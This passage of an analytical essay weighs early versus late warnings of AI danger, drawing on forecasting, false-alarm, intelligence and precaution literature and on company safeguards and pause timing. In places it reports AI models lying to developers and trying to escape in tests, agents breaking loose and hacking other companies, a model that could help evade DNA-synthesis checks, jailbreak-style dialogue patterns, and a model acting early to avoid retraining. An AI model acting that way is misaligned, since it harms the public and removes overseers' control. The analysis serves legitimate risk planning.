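*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The report separates measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives from measures that make sense only on a particular timeline. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems, ways of tracking their progress and forums for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which assume that AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which assumes that it is distant.

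Most of the first group are general hedges or ways to gather information. Sarma and colleagues recommend them whatever a decision-maker believes about timelines, but each measure still has to be worth its cost. If a hedge is worth 4 without any warning and costs 0.4 a year to maintain, ten years of maintenance will cancel out its value. Uncertainty about timing therefore favours preparation that is cheap to maintain over stockpiles that need regular replacement.

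Sarma and colleagues' treatment of unemployment shows how to combine a hedge with a late signal. Governments can wait for measurable job losses before paying out more support, but they have to start setting up the insurance and retraining systems earlier, because that takes years of legislative and administrative work. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures they describe may not be ready if AGI arrives within a few years, and they see this as a reason to start at once and put the quickest ones first.

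Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed milestones that once seemed remarkable, such as professional examinations, and no single one caused a dramatic change in policy. The right threshold is hard to define in advance, people disagree about what crossing it means, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They prefer triggers that prompt a reassessment, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

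Forecast-based financing can be more automatic because a river gauge gives a clear reading and forecasters can check their thresholds against past floods. Even without such records, a government could let a trigger release money for a cheap hedge and decide later whether to fund the expensive response. If the threshold proved badly chosen, the mistake would cost 2 rather than 12.

#### The asymmetry argument

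Advocates of early preparation often argue that preparing too little for advanced AI would do far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues take this argument seriously but warn that, at the extreme, it can justify almost any precautionary spending, because advocates can defend each further measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe. They add that the harms of excessive caution are easy to overlook. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost.

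The argument for hedging has a limit, because each hedge is worth only the extra loss it averts. Suppose the government has already raised the share of the loss that a late response would avert to 70 percent, and a second hedge, also costing 2, would raise it to 80 percent. The second hedge is worth at most 2.8 after an alarm and 1 without a forecast, so the government should buy it only after an alarm. A third hedge at the same cost that raised the share to 85 percent would be worth at most 1.4 after an alarm, so the government should not buy it at all. Multiplying the 28 percent chance of harm by the whole loss of 100 would wrongly value each hedge at 28 and lead the government to buy all three.

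This limit is weaker when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss were 100 times as large, with everything else the same, all three hedges would easily pass. But money and skilled staff would still be scarce, so the government would have to work out which hedge averted the most loss per dollar. The asymmetry argument can't be used to rank them because it applies equally to all three.

### What later AI could do instead

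Advanced AI might make some preparation unnecessary. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a period in which AI does most research and compresses a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They agree in some cases with the view that people need only make sure such AI does what they intend, since it could then solve the remaining problems. For example, searching for new drugs by hand is less worthwhile if AI will soon search much faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late in the period.

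In the running example, later AI help would make a late response without a hedge more effective. If that help were certain to raise the share of the loss averted to 70 percent, and the hedge could do no better, the hedge would be worth nothing. If the chance of that help were 50 percent, the most the government should pay for the hedge after an alarm would fall by half, from 11.2 to 5.6.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why some work can't wait. A problem may arrive before AI can help with it. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then control the more advanced AI that might have restored the balance. Some tasks, such as negotiating treaties, training officials or waiting for a leader's term to end, would stay slow even with more intelligence. Early decisions can also set lasting precedents. Diplomats may reach major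 new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

An early warning can also help rivals reach a bargain because it is vague about who will win. Before anyone knows who will lead in AI, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the resulting power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. A precise forecast of the winner would remove the incentive to agree, and once one country has won, it has little reason to share. The bargain still depends on each side trusting the other to keep its word.

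MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that little would be lost on much of this preparation if the rapid progress never comes. They cite if-then commitments, which require a safeguard only after tests show a specified danger, and compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance once there is smoke under the kitchen door. But a homeowner still weighs the premium against the chance of a fire, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do not estimate the cost of most of their proposals. Training civil servants to use AI is probably cheap enough to be worth doing without further warning. Slowing AI development, which they also discuss, could mean giving up large benefits and would probably need international agreement, so the case for it depends much more on how likely the danger is.

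## False alarms and lost credibility

The government in the running example responds to every alarm, no matter how many earlier ones were false. Real officials and the public may lose patience.

False alarms have three bad effects. People spend money and effort on a response they did not need, which the two-signal model already includes. The response can also do harm. In 1976, the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Health officials estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. In the model, harm like this belongs in C because it follows every response, whether or not the alarm was right.

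A false alarm can also make people less likely to act on the next warning. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes this in Carnation, Washington, a town with a history of false sirens. Each time the alarm sounded, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming.

### Lost credibility in the model

Let r be the probability that the government responds to an early alarm. A government that ignores an alarm gives up the saving if the danger is real, but avoids a needless expense if it is not. So r multiplies the whole of the earlier formula:

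V(early) = r × [ph(aL − C) − (1 − p)fC]

In the running example, the early signal is worth 3.30 times r, the share of alarms the government responds to. If past false alarms have reduced r to 50 percent, the early signal is worth 1.65, less than the late signal's 1.80. The two are worth the same when r is about 55 percent.

A government with both warnings loses less, because the late one can still prompt the weaker response if officials ignore an early alarm about a real danger. Halving r therefore lowers the combined value from 3.84 to 2.82. But if the same agency issues both warnings and officials start ignoring half of its late ones too, the combined value falls to about 2.2.

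Forecasters could try to protect their credibility by warning less often. Suppose a stricter version of the forecast catches 50 percent of real dangers instead of 70, and gives a false alarm in 8 percent of harmless cases instead of 20. If the government always responded, the stricter version would be worth slightly less, 3.04 against 3.30. But 41 percent of its alarms would be right instead of 28 percent. If that better record raised r, the chance that the government responds to an alarm, from 50 to 80 percent, the stricter forecast would be worth 2.43, compared with 1.65 for the original.

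Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculated how probable an event should be before forecasters warn of it, given that false alarms make people less likely to respond. In their simplest case, forecasts of every probability are equally common, and the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold. If protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss, forecasters following the static rule, which ignores lost credibility, would warn at almost any probability, but the best threshold is 58 percent. The UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60 percent, for its early warnings of severe weather.

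Raising the threshold helps much less when confident forecasts are rare and people tolerate few false alarms. In that case, Roulston and Smith found that it reduced average costs by less than 5 percent, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can hardly ever give. Early warnings about AI are probably in this position. A forecaster who waited to be 58 percent sure of an AI-caused epidemic might never issue a warning.

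### Whether people stop responding

Roulston and Smith assumed that false alarms reduce compliance, but admitted that the strength of the effect was poorly understood. Researchers can measure it using tornado warnings in the United States, because about three quarters of them are false and the share varies from place to place.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. This is a large effect, but the data don't show what people did when they heard the warnings.

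Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone soon after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. People were less likely to protect themselves in counties where more of the recent warnings had been false. By the study's estimates, each increase of ten percentage points in the share of false warnings cut the odds of sheltering, rather than doing nothing, by about 39 percent.

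The people Trainor and colleagues interviewed did not seem to know how often warnings were false. About 65 percent rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. These ratings also did not predict who took protective action. If false alarms discourage people, it is apparently not because people track how many warnings were false. Only 11 percent of the households in the sample responded, and the researchers urge caution about the result.

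A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect among 4,162 adults surveyed in the southeastern United States. A county's actual record of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it. However, this was a weak test, because the counties' records hardly differed. On average, about 87 percent of warnings in the participants' counties had been false, and about 30 percent of participants lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false.

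Experiments can vary the number of false alarms directly. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. A computer that advised salting at that threshold gave a false alarm 64 percent of the time. Raising the threshold to 30 percent reduced the false alarm rate only to 60 percent, and did not significantly change how often volunteers followed the advice or how well they decided.

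Telling people the chance of freezing helped more. With the computer's advice alone, volunteers' choices cost an average of about $1,050 a night, compared with $920 for the best possible choices. Adding the probability reduced the average to about $990, closing nearly half the gap. But the experiment provides little evidence about large changes in reliability, since even its strictest computer was wrong 53 percent of the time.

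The reason for a false alarm seems to matter too. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that people usually keep responding to warnings if they understand why an alarm was false, and that openness from the agency that issued it helps preserve trust. People learn something different from a siren that sounds by mistake than from a reasonable warning about a storm that then weakens.

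Officials deciding about AI may be less forgiving of false alarms than householders are of false tornado warnings. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes and costs almost nothing, but a minister who spends $12 billion on an epidemic that never comes will have to justify the spending.

#### How much lead time saves lives

*Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008), Simmons and Sutter's study of tornadoes from 1986 to 2002, found that warnings reduced injuries by more than 40 percent at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes. With longer warnings, deaths were higher than with no warning, but this result depended on five tornadoes. According to Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, only about 300 of the 18,000 tornadoes studied killed anyone, so a few severe storms could easily distort the figures.

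The safest reading is that more than 15 minutes' warning had no clear added benefit. A family that needs three minutes to reach the basement gains little from 30 minutes' notice. Similarly, residents along the White Cart Water gained nothing from a sixth hour of warning.

Tornado forecasters have since given up some lead time. MPR News' *Tornado warning times are shrinking* (2017) reports that lead time fell from 13–15 minutes in 2005–11 to eight minutes by 2015. Lim and colleagues link the decline to a greater emphasis on avoiding false alarms, which have also become less common. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that lead time and false alarms affect casualties about equally, so they saw little to gain from accepting more false alarms to warn earlier, or from warning later to reduce false alarms.

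### How often regulators act on false alarms

Under the precautionary principle, regulators should act against serious possible harm before the evidence is conclusive. Opponents often say that this leads to rules against harmless things. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed regulators for examples, and collected 88 cases that someone had described as a false alarm.

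They accepted only four of the 88 as false alarms: the 1976 swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and the feared return of southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. They judged that in most of the others the risk was real, the evidence was still unsettled or regulators had never acted on the alarm. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner concluded from the same cases that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precaution.

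A critic objected that the analysis had counted many highly uncertain risks as real without evidence of harm. For example, it had sometimes treated a risk as real because nobody knew of a safe level of exposure, or because regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions implied a danger. If even a quarter of the 84 cases rejected as false alarms had been misjudged, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 25.

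The count also doesn't measure how often precaution goes wrong, however one classifies the cases. Hansen and colleagues upheld four of the 88 accusations, but to work out regulators' false-alarm rate, they would have needed to know how many harmless products regulators had considered and how many of those regulators had restricted. Some false alarms may never come to light. Once a regulator bans a product, fewer people use it and fewer scientists study it, so evidence that it was safe may never appear.

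Comparing false alarms with missed dangers has a similar problem. The European Environment Agency's reports on early warnings mostly describe dangers that governments ignored, but their editors were looking for such cases. The review does show that critics' lists of false alarms need checking, and that a genuine false alarm can lead to deaths as well as financial losses.

### Unlucky forecasts and wrong probabilities

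A warning can prove false even if the forecaster made no mistake. If a forecaster gives a 75 percent chance of a flood on 100 occasions, about 25 of them should pass without one. Thompson and Gibbins distinguish this kind of error, in which the forecast is sound but the less likely outcome occurs, from one in which the probabilities are wrong.

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* shows how easily people mistake a false alarm for a bad estimate. The boy says there is a 5 percent chance of a wolf, the villagers find none, and they decide that his probabilities are wrong. But if he is right, there should be no wolf 19 times in 20. Even after 20 such warnings, there is a 36 percent chance that no wolf has appeared. If the true chance each time were only 1 percent, that figure would be 82 percent. So 20 warnings without a wolf are only about 2.3 times as likely if the boy is exaggerating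 fivefold as they are if he is right.

In the running example, the government gains by responding even though most alarms are false, so the example already allows for bad luck. Wrong probabilities are more dangerous than bad luck. If an alarm meant a 10 percent chance of harm instead of 28, each response would cost 12 and avert 9 on average, for an average loss of 3. If an alarm meant a 50 percent chance, the government might wrongly reject responses that cost between 28 and 50 percent of the loss they would avert.

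Thompson and Gibbins point out that an insurer can spread bad luck over many events, but a flooded community can't offset its losses with a good outcome elsewhere. Insurers worry more about errors in the model, and protect themselves by writing short contracts that they can revise as new data arrive. One aid scheme similarly adjusted its triggers according to how often they went off in practice.

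Forecasters of AI catastrophes have no such record, and each new generation of models may make the little evidence they have less relevant. A government could set dates to review its measures, as the insurers do, but it would still revise them mostly on judgement.

Forecasts about AI progress are easier to check. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) did worst, and AI experts also underestimated progress. Company leaders expected slightly too much progress. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

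Most of these errors are in the same direction, so they look more like the result of wrong probabilities than of bad luck. But the errors are not independent, because one period of unexpectedly fast progress would make many forecasts too low at once.

The errors in Todd's scores also concern only how soon AI models gain capabilities. The probability of an AI-assisted epidemic depends both on how soon models become capable enough and on how likely an epidemic is once they are. Forecasters can be too cautious about the pace of progress and too alarmed about the harm that follows. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, AI helped novices in the laboratory much less than forecasters had predicted.

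If models improve faster than expected, an early warning gives less lead time than it seems to, and a law that takes five years to pass may come too late. That is a reason to begin slow responses sooner, but it does not show that the danger is more likely.

### Lessons from surprise attacks

Even a well-calibrated warning is worth nothing if nobody acts on it. Erik Dahl, a political scientist and former US naval intelligence officer, argues in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that broad warnings usually fail for this reason. He compared attacks that succeeded with attacks that intelligence helped prevent or defeat. Broad, strategic warnings were often available in both, but stopping an attack depended on specific, tactical intelligence and on officials willing to listen to it.

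Pearl Harbor and Midway show the contrast between vague and precise warnings. On November 27, 1941, Washington sent the Pacific Fleet a "war warning" that listed likely targets in Southeast Asia but did not mention Hawaii. Six months later, Navy codebreakers worked out where and roughly when Japan would attack next. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them, and his carriers were waiting near Midway. In 1993, an informant inside a group planning to bomb New York landmarks gave the FBI enough detail to arrest the plotters. In August 2001, an intelligence briefing told President George W. Bush that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike in the United States, but it did not identify the plot.

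In the two-signal model, Dahl's argument means r is low for early warnings and high for late ones. If officials respond to fewer than 55 percent of early alarms, the late signal is worth more in the running example, even though the response to it is much weaker. This is a serious objection to relying on vague warnings about AI.

The case for precise warnings applies best to measures that need a named target. The FBI can't arrest a plotter it hasn't identified, but a DNA-synthesis company can screen every order without knowing who is planning an attack. The record may also understate what broad warnings achieve. If a general warning leads airlines to strengthen cockpit doors and a would-be hijacker gives up, historians have no plot to count. Precise intelligence also often depends on earlier preparation. The US Navy began working on Japan's main naval code before the two countries were at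 war, and without that work Nimitz might have had no precise warning to trust.

Richard Betts, another political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable and that the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who receive warnings, not from the people who gather the information. A more sensitive warning system catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms, which make leaders less responsive.

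Israel's experience in 1973 fits this account. In May, the army's chief of staff ordered a partial mobilisation after signs that Egypt might attack, although military intelligence thought war unlikely. No attack came. In October, the signs were much stronger, but military intelligence again thought war unlikely, and Israel did not order a general mobilisation until the morning of the attack. The May alarm was probably one of the causes of the delay. It may not have been false, because the mobilisation may have deterred Egypt, and the absence of an attack does not show whether it did.

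Ariel Levite's *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) used Pearl Harbor and Midway to argue that the quality of information matters more than Betts allowed. Betts disputed this in a 1989 review, and Levite replied. Midway is hard to generalise from, because the United States was already at war and Nimitz needed no persuading that Japan would attack somewhere. A government that has never seen an AI catastrophe would be harder to convince that one was coming.

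Betts and Dahl both think that whether a warning works depends heavily on the people who receive it. They differ more on the remedy. Dahl wants better tactical intelligence and officials who are ready to use it, while Betts, in *Surprise Attack* (1982), recommended planning defences that could withstand a surprise. For AI, Betts's approach favours precautions that still help when the warning fails.

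### Whether AI will give a clear warning

If officials act only on specific evidence, much depends on whether AI produces any before it is too late. People in AI safety often call an alarming but limited incident a "warning shot". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), advise against waiting for one. *Will there be warning shots?*, published online in August 2025 to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why.

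Yudkowsky and Soares think a clear incident may never come. A superintelligent system that meant to take control would not make a clumsy attempt first, and weaker systems may do nothing alarming enough to settle the argument. In tests, AI models had already lied to their developers and tried to escape from the computers running them. Around 2010, some people expected such behaviour to make the world take notice. The actual reaction was what Yudkowsky and Soares call "a collective shrug", partly because the behaviour was rare and occurred in artificial settings. As it becomes familiar, slightly worse examples may stop being news.

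They also doubt that a disaster would lead to the right response. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world needed more advanced AI to defend itself. Covid-19 did not lead to a global ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory accident as its cause.

Other people in AI safety consider partial failures more likely. Companies replace their models often, so a model with harmful aims might act before it was strong enough to succeed because it expected retraining to change those aims if it waited. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, and a model could overestimate its chances of success. People can also misuse a model that is far from superintelligent, so a serious incident doesn't have to involve a model with its own aims.

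An incident would still have to meet five conditions before it led to restraint: it must happen early enough, people must notice it, trace it to AI and conclude that AI needs limits, and a workable response must be ready. Moderate doubts about each condition add up quickly. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of all five would be about 17 percent. In the running example, a late signal that worked that rarely would be worth less than the early one, even if the late response averted the entire loss.

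Tracing an epidemic to AI could be especially hard. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed, and a virus designed with AI's help might look no different from a natural one. An AI company's records could show that its model was involved, but only if the company had kept the relevant conversations and the attacker had not spread the work across several models.

This uncertainty tempts people to overstate weak evidence. A researcher who presents an ambiguous laboratory result as proof of danger may get a quicker reaction, but if the result does not hold up, officials will have a reason to discount the next warning. Rival governments may distrust such warnings from the start. LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment suggests that it is better to state the probability along with the recommendation.

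Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an incident can help if people have prepared for it. Their example is the US government's overthrow of the Iraqi government after the September 11 attacks. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some US officials already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. A shock can let people carry out a plan they already have, even if the plan doesn't suit the danger.

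Preparation can also lead people to act on a vague warning. Anthropic, for example, turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 under rules it had set in advance.

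## Preparing safeguards at AI companies

Anthropic could turn on stricter protections when it launched Claude Opus 4 because it had already built them. Some safeguards take days to put in place, and others take years. A company that waits for clear evidence of danger has time only for the quick ones.

### Which safeguards can wait

The time available varies too, because different dangers begin at different points in a model's life. Customers can't misuse a model before its release, so filters against misuse have to work by release day. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as training produces them. A model that acts against its developers' wishes can do harm once employees start using it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and quickly reached the internet, and that by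 July they were hacking other companies. A test of a finished model can therefore come early enough to prepare the filters but too late to secure the weights, which thieves could already have taken.

Misuse filters are the quickest safeguards to adjust. OpenAI needed at most 18 days to correct the fault that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra. Building a filter that determined users can't get around takes much longer. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) observed that certain patterns of dialogue could get commercial models to break their rules on nearly any task. Nobody knew when developers would solve this without making the models refuse almost everything. A company can therefore wait for a precise test result before adjusting an existing filter, but it needs to start developing a stronger one before that result arrives.

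A company can begin a staged release almost immediately, since it only has to withhold access. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes doing this inside the company as well. For a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90, employees could use a new version of a model only for safety testing. The period would begin when the developer gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the weights. The company can widen or narrow access later, unless it has published the weights. Staged release mainly gives the company time, so it helps most when the company has something useful to do with it.

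Protecting weights from a state's intelligence service takes much longer. Karnofsky warns that strong security against outsiders, who may have help from employees, could require a lot of planning and capacity building in advance. He doesn't say how many months, but Anthropic had more than 100 security controls in May 2025 and still delayed training its next model 18 months later, partly because it wanted better security. The company can relax controls that prove unnecessary, but it can't get stolen weights back.

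Estimates vary widely of how much time is needed for alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that making the risk very small would take many years. On either view, a company that waits for a clear test result three months before release will start this research too late.

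| Safeguard | Time it needs | Can the company undo it? | Can it wait for a test of the finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting an existing misuse filter | Days or weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Building a filter that determined users can't evade | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Staged release | Almost none to begin | Yes, unless it publishes the weights | Yes |
| Protecting weights from states | More than 18 months so far at Anthropic | Yes, but it can't undo a theft | No |
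| Alignment research | From a year or two (Amodei) to many years (Lifland) | It can't recover the cost but keeps the knowledge | No |

### If-then commitments

One way a company can prepare the slow safeguards is to make an if-then commitment. It promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if those protections are missing. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure that customers could not easily get that help.

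Some dangers don't need a commitment like this. If quick, cheap measures would reduce a risk to a low level, Karnofsky thinks developers can take them as soon as the risk seems somewhat plausible. The government in the running example should likewise buy a cheap enough hedge without waiting for an alarm. He also sets aside harms that society could contain after the first incidents. If AI made fraud easier, for example, banks might improve their fraud detection before the losses grew very large. The remaining dangers could do at least tens of billions of dollars of damage and need protections that are hard to put in place. His six candidate tripwires include advising a nonexpert on a biological weapon, speeding up the discovery of software flaws and automating AI research.

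The company also needs a test to show whether a model has reached the tripwire. Most tests in 2024, such as written questions about biological weapons, were much easier than the dangerous task itself. A model that failed them was almost certainly safe in that respect, but passing was only weak evidence of danger. In the two-signal model, an easy test has a high hit rate, but its false-alarm rate rises as models improve. Once every new model passes and sets off the alarm, the alarm no longer helps distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

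Karnofsky therefore suggests describing a "limit eval" for each tripwire, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. In one such test, a model would have to guide an amateur through all of a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. If the model passed, the company should assume that it was probably dangerous in the real world, even without proof, because no better test would be available. Describing the limit eval also helps researchers design tests that are easier to run, which measure skills a model would need to pass it.

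#### How early the alarm should sound

When a safeguard takes a long time to build, a company needs an alarm that goes off well before a model reaches the tripwire. Suppose the safeguard takes six months to build and the company tests its models every two months. A model could pass the alarm level the day after a test, and the company wouldn't find out until the next one, so the alarm level has to be at least eight months of progress below the tripwire.

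If progress then doubles in speed, the same margin lasts only four months. Up to two of those months could pass before the next test, leaving as little as two months for a six-month job. A similar speedup may have happened at Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that defines its margins by test scores has to widen them when progress accelerates, or its warnings will leave less and less time to prepare.

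A company with too small a margin can still keep its commitment by delaying the model, in this example by four months. But a delay that long could lose the company its lead if competitors are only a few months behind. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A wider margin produces more false alarms, but it makes a company less likely to have to choose between its commitment and its lead.

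### Acting under doubt in 2025

Both Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards in 2025 before they knew whether a model had reached the capability threshold that required them. In May, Anthropic turned on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4. These imposed little burden, and the company could remove them later.

OpenAI faced similar doubt in July with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer by itself. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for High capability. It treated the model as High anyway, training it to refuse dangerous requests and keeping automated monitors on at all times. Such monitors use computing power and sometimes hinder legitimate biologists, but OpenAI could loosen them at any time.

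Both alarms may have been early. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues that summer, novices with leading AI models did no better than novices with only the internet. But even if neither model was dangerous, the companies lost little by acting. In an invented example, such protections cost $50 million a year and would avert two thirds of a $100 billion loss. They would be worth having if the yearly chance of that loss was above about 1 in 1,300, which is too small for tests to rule out.

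A company that counts only its own losses would require a much higher chance of harm before adopting protections. If it expected to bear 1 percent of the damage, with the rest falling on the public, the same protections would pay for themselves only if the yearly chance of that damage was above 7.5 percent. This is one reason to set the rule before a warning arrives, when nobody yet knows which product it will delay.

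Starting early also gave the companies practice with filters that became more important later. By October 2026, when an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra would help people evade DNA-synthesis checks if asked, OpenAI's separate biological filters were an important second safeguard.

### Mythos Preview and the limits of repair

Anthropic and OpenAI lost little by acting before they were certain a threshold had been reached. A cybersecurity case shows what can go wrong when a warning is precise but late. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that by March 2026 Anthropic had discovered that Claude Mythos Preview could hack at the level of a nation state. In April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

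This warning was very precise. The model identified particular flaws in particular programs, whereas a forecast might have said only that AI would make hacking easier. But defenders had little time, because OpenAI's agents began attacking other companies in July, about three months after the announcement.

They also had too few people to make the repairs. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4 percent of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. If the 217 repairs took seven months, the rest would take about 13 years at the same rate.

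The situation may be better. Maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the list, and AI can help write repairs as well as find flaws. Still, these numbers show why more precision would have added little. If maintainers can repair only 200 flaws before attackers catch up, a list of 5,000 protects users no better than a list of 1,000, unless it helps maintainers choose the right 200.

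Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. If that share held for the 4,866 flaws, attackers would use about 68 of them, fewer than maintainers had already repaired. The most valuable extra information would therefore be which flaws attackers were likely to use. A longer list of unrepaired flaws could even do harm if it leaked.

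Karnofsky's list of tripwires, published 15 months before March 2026, provided an earlier, vaguer warning. It included AI that could dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws. It gave no date and named no program, so nobody could have used it to repair anything. But it would have been enough to justify paying more maintainers and finding ways to install updates faster, which help whichever flaws turn up. Without this preparation, the defenders' response was weak even though their late signal was almost perfect. In the two-signal model, such preparation raises b, the share of the loss that the late response averts.

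### When a safety pause helps most

A company can also gain time by pausing development. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out when a pause does the most good if the company uses the freed computing power for safety research. Gan is mainly concerned with uncertainty about how much safety research achieves, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limits deal with uncertainty about how dangerous a technology is.

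Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. If development continues at full speed, AI surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive work 18 months later. The probability of a catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is 75 percent over those 18 months.

Gan describes the danger as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386.

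A pause has two opposite effects. Researchers learn things that make every later model safer, but the current model remains in use and could still cause a catastrophe. For a short pause, the hazard saved per month is

mA − w

Here A is the total hazard still ahead, m is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model in use. At the start of the scenario, A is 1.386, m is 0.186 and w is about 0.002, so a pause reduces the total hazard at a rate of about 0.255 a month.

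After 12 months, the research has reduced the hazard ahead to e^(−12m), or about 11 percent, of its original size. That leaves a hazard of 0.149, and the year of waiting adds 0.011. The total of 0.160 gives a 15 percent probability of catastrophe, instead of 75 percent. This assumes that after the pause the company follows the path it would have followed anyway, a year late.

The same pause does much less if it starts later. Gan gives the first and last results in this table, and the others follow from the same formulas and inputs:

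| Month in which the 12-month pause starts | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 9.2 | about 24% |
| 12 | about 31% |
| 15 | about 50% |
| 16.7 | 75% (no benefit) |

A later pause comes after some of the danger has passed, and it leaves a more dangerous model in use. By month 16.7 these effects cancel out the benefit of the research, and after that a pause increases the risk.

At full speed, the hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 at the end, and three quarters of the total comes in the last three months. But the best time to pause is while the models are still fairly harmless and the evidence of danger is weakest. A company that waited for unmistakable signs in month 15 would lose more than half of the possible reduction in risk.

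#### When waiting is better

Safety research may become more productive as models improve, and lessons from weak models may not apply to stronger ones. Either would be a reason to pause later. In Gan's scenario, tripling research productivity by the end of the period doesn't change the best starting date. If half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end, the best date moves only to month 2.1, and the gain from waiting until then is negligible.

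If both conditions hold, the best date to pause moves to month 9.2. Even then, pausing immediately leaves a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 27 percent for pausing in month 9.2. Pausing too early raises the risk by three percentage points, while waiting until month 9.2 in the original scenario raises it by about nine. A company choosing between these two dates would have to be about 74 percent sure that both conditions held for waiting to make sense.

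#### What the numbers rest on

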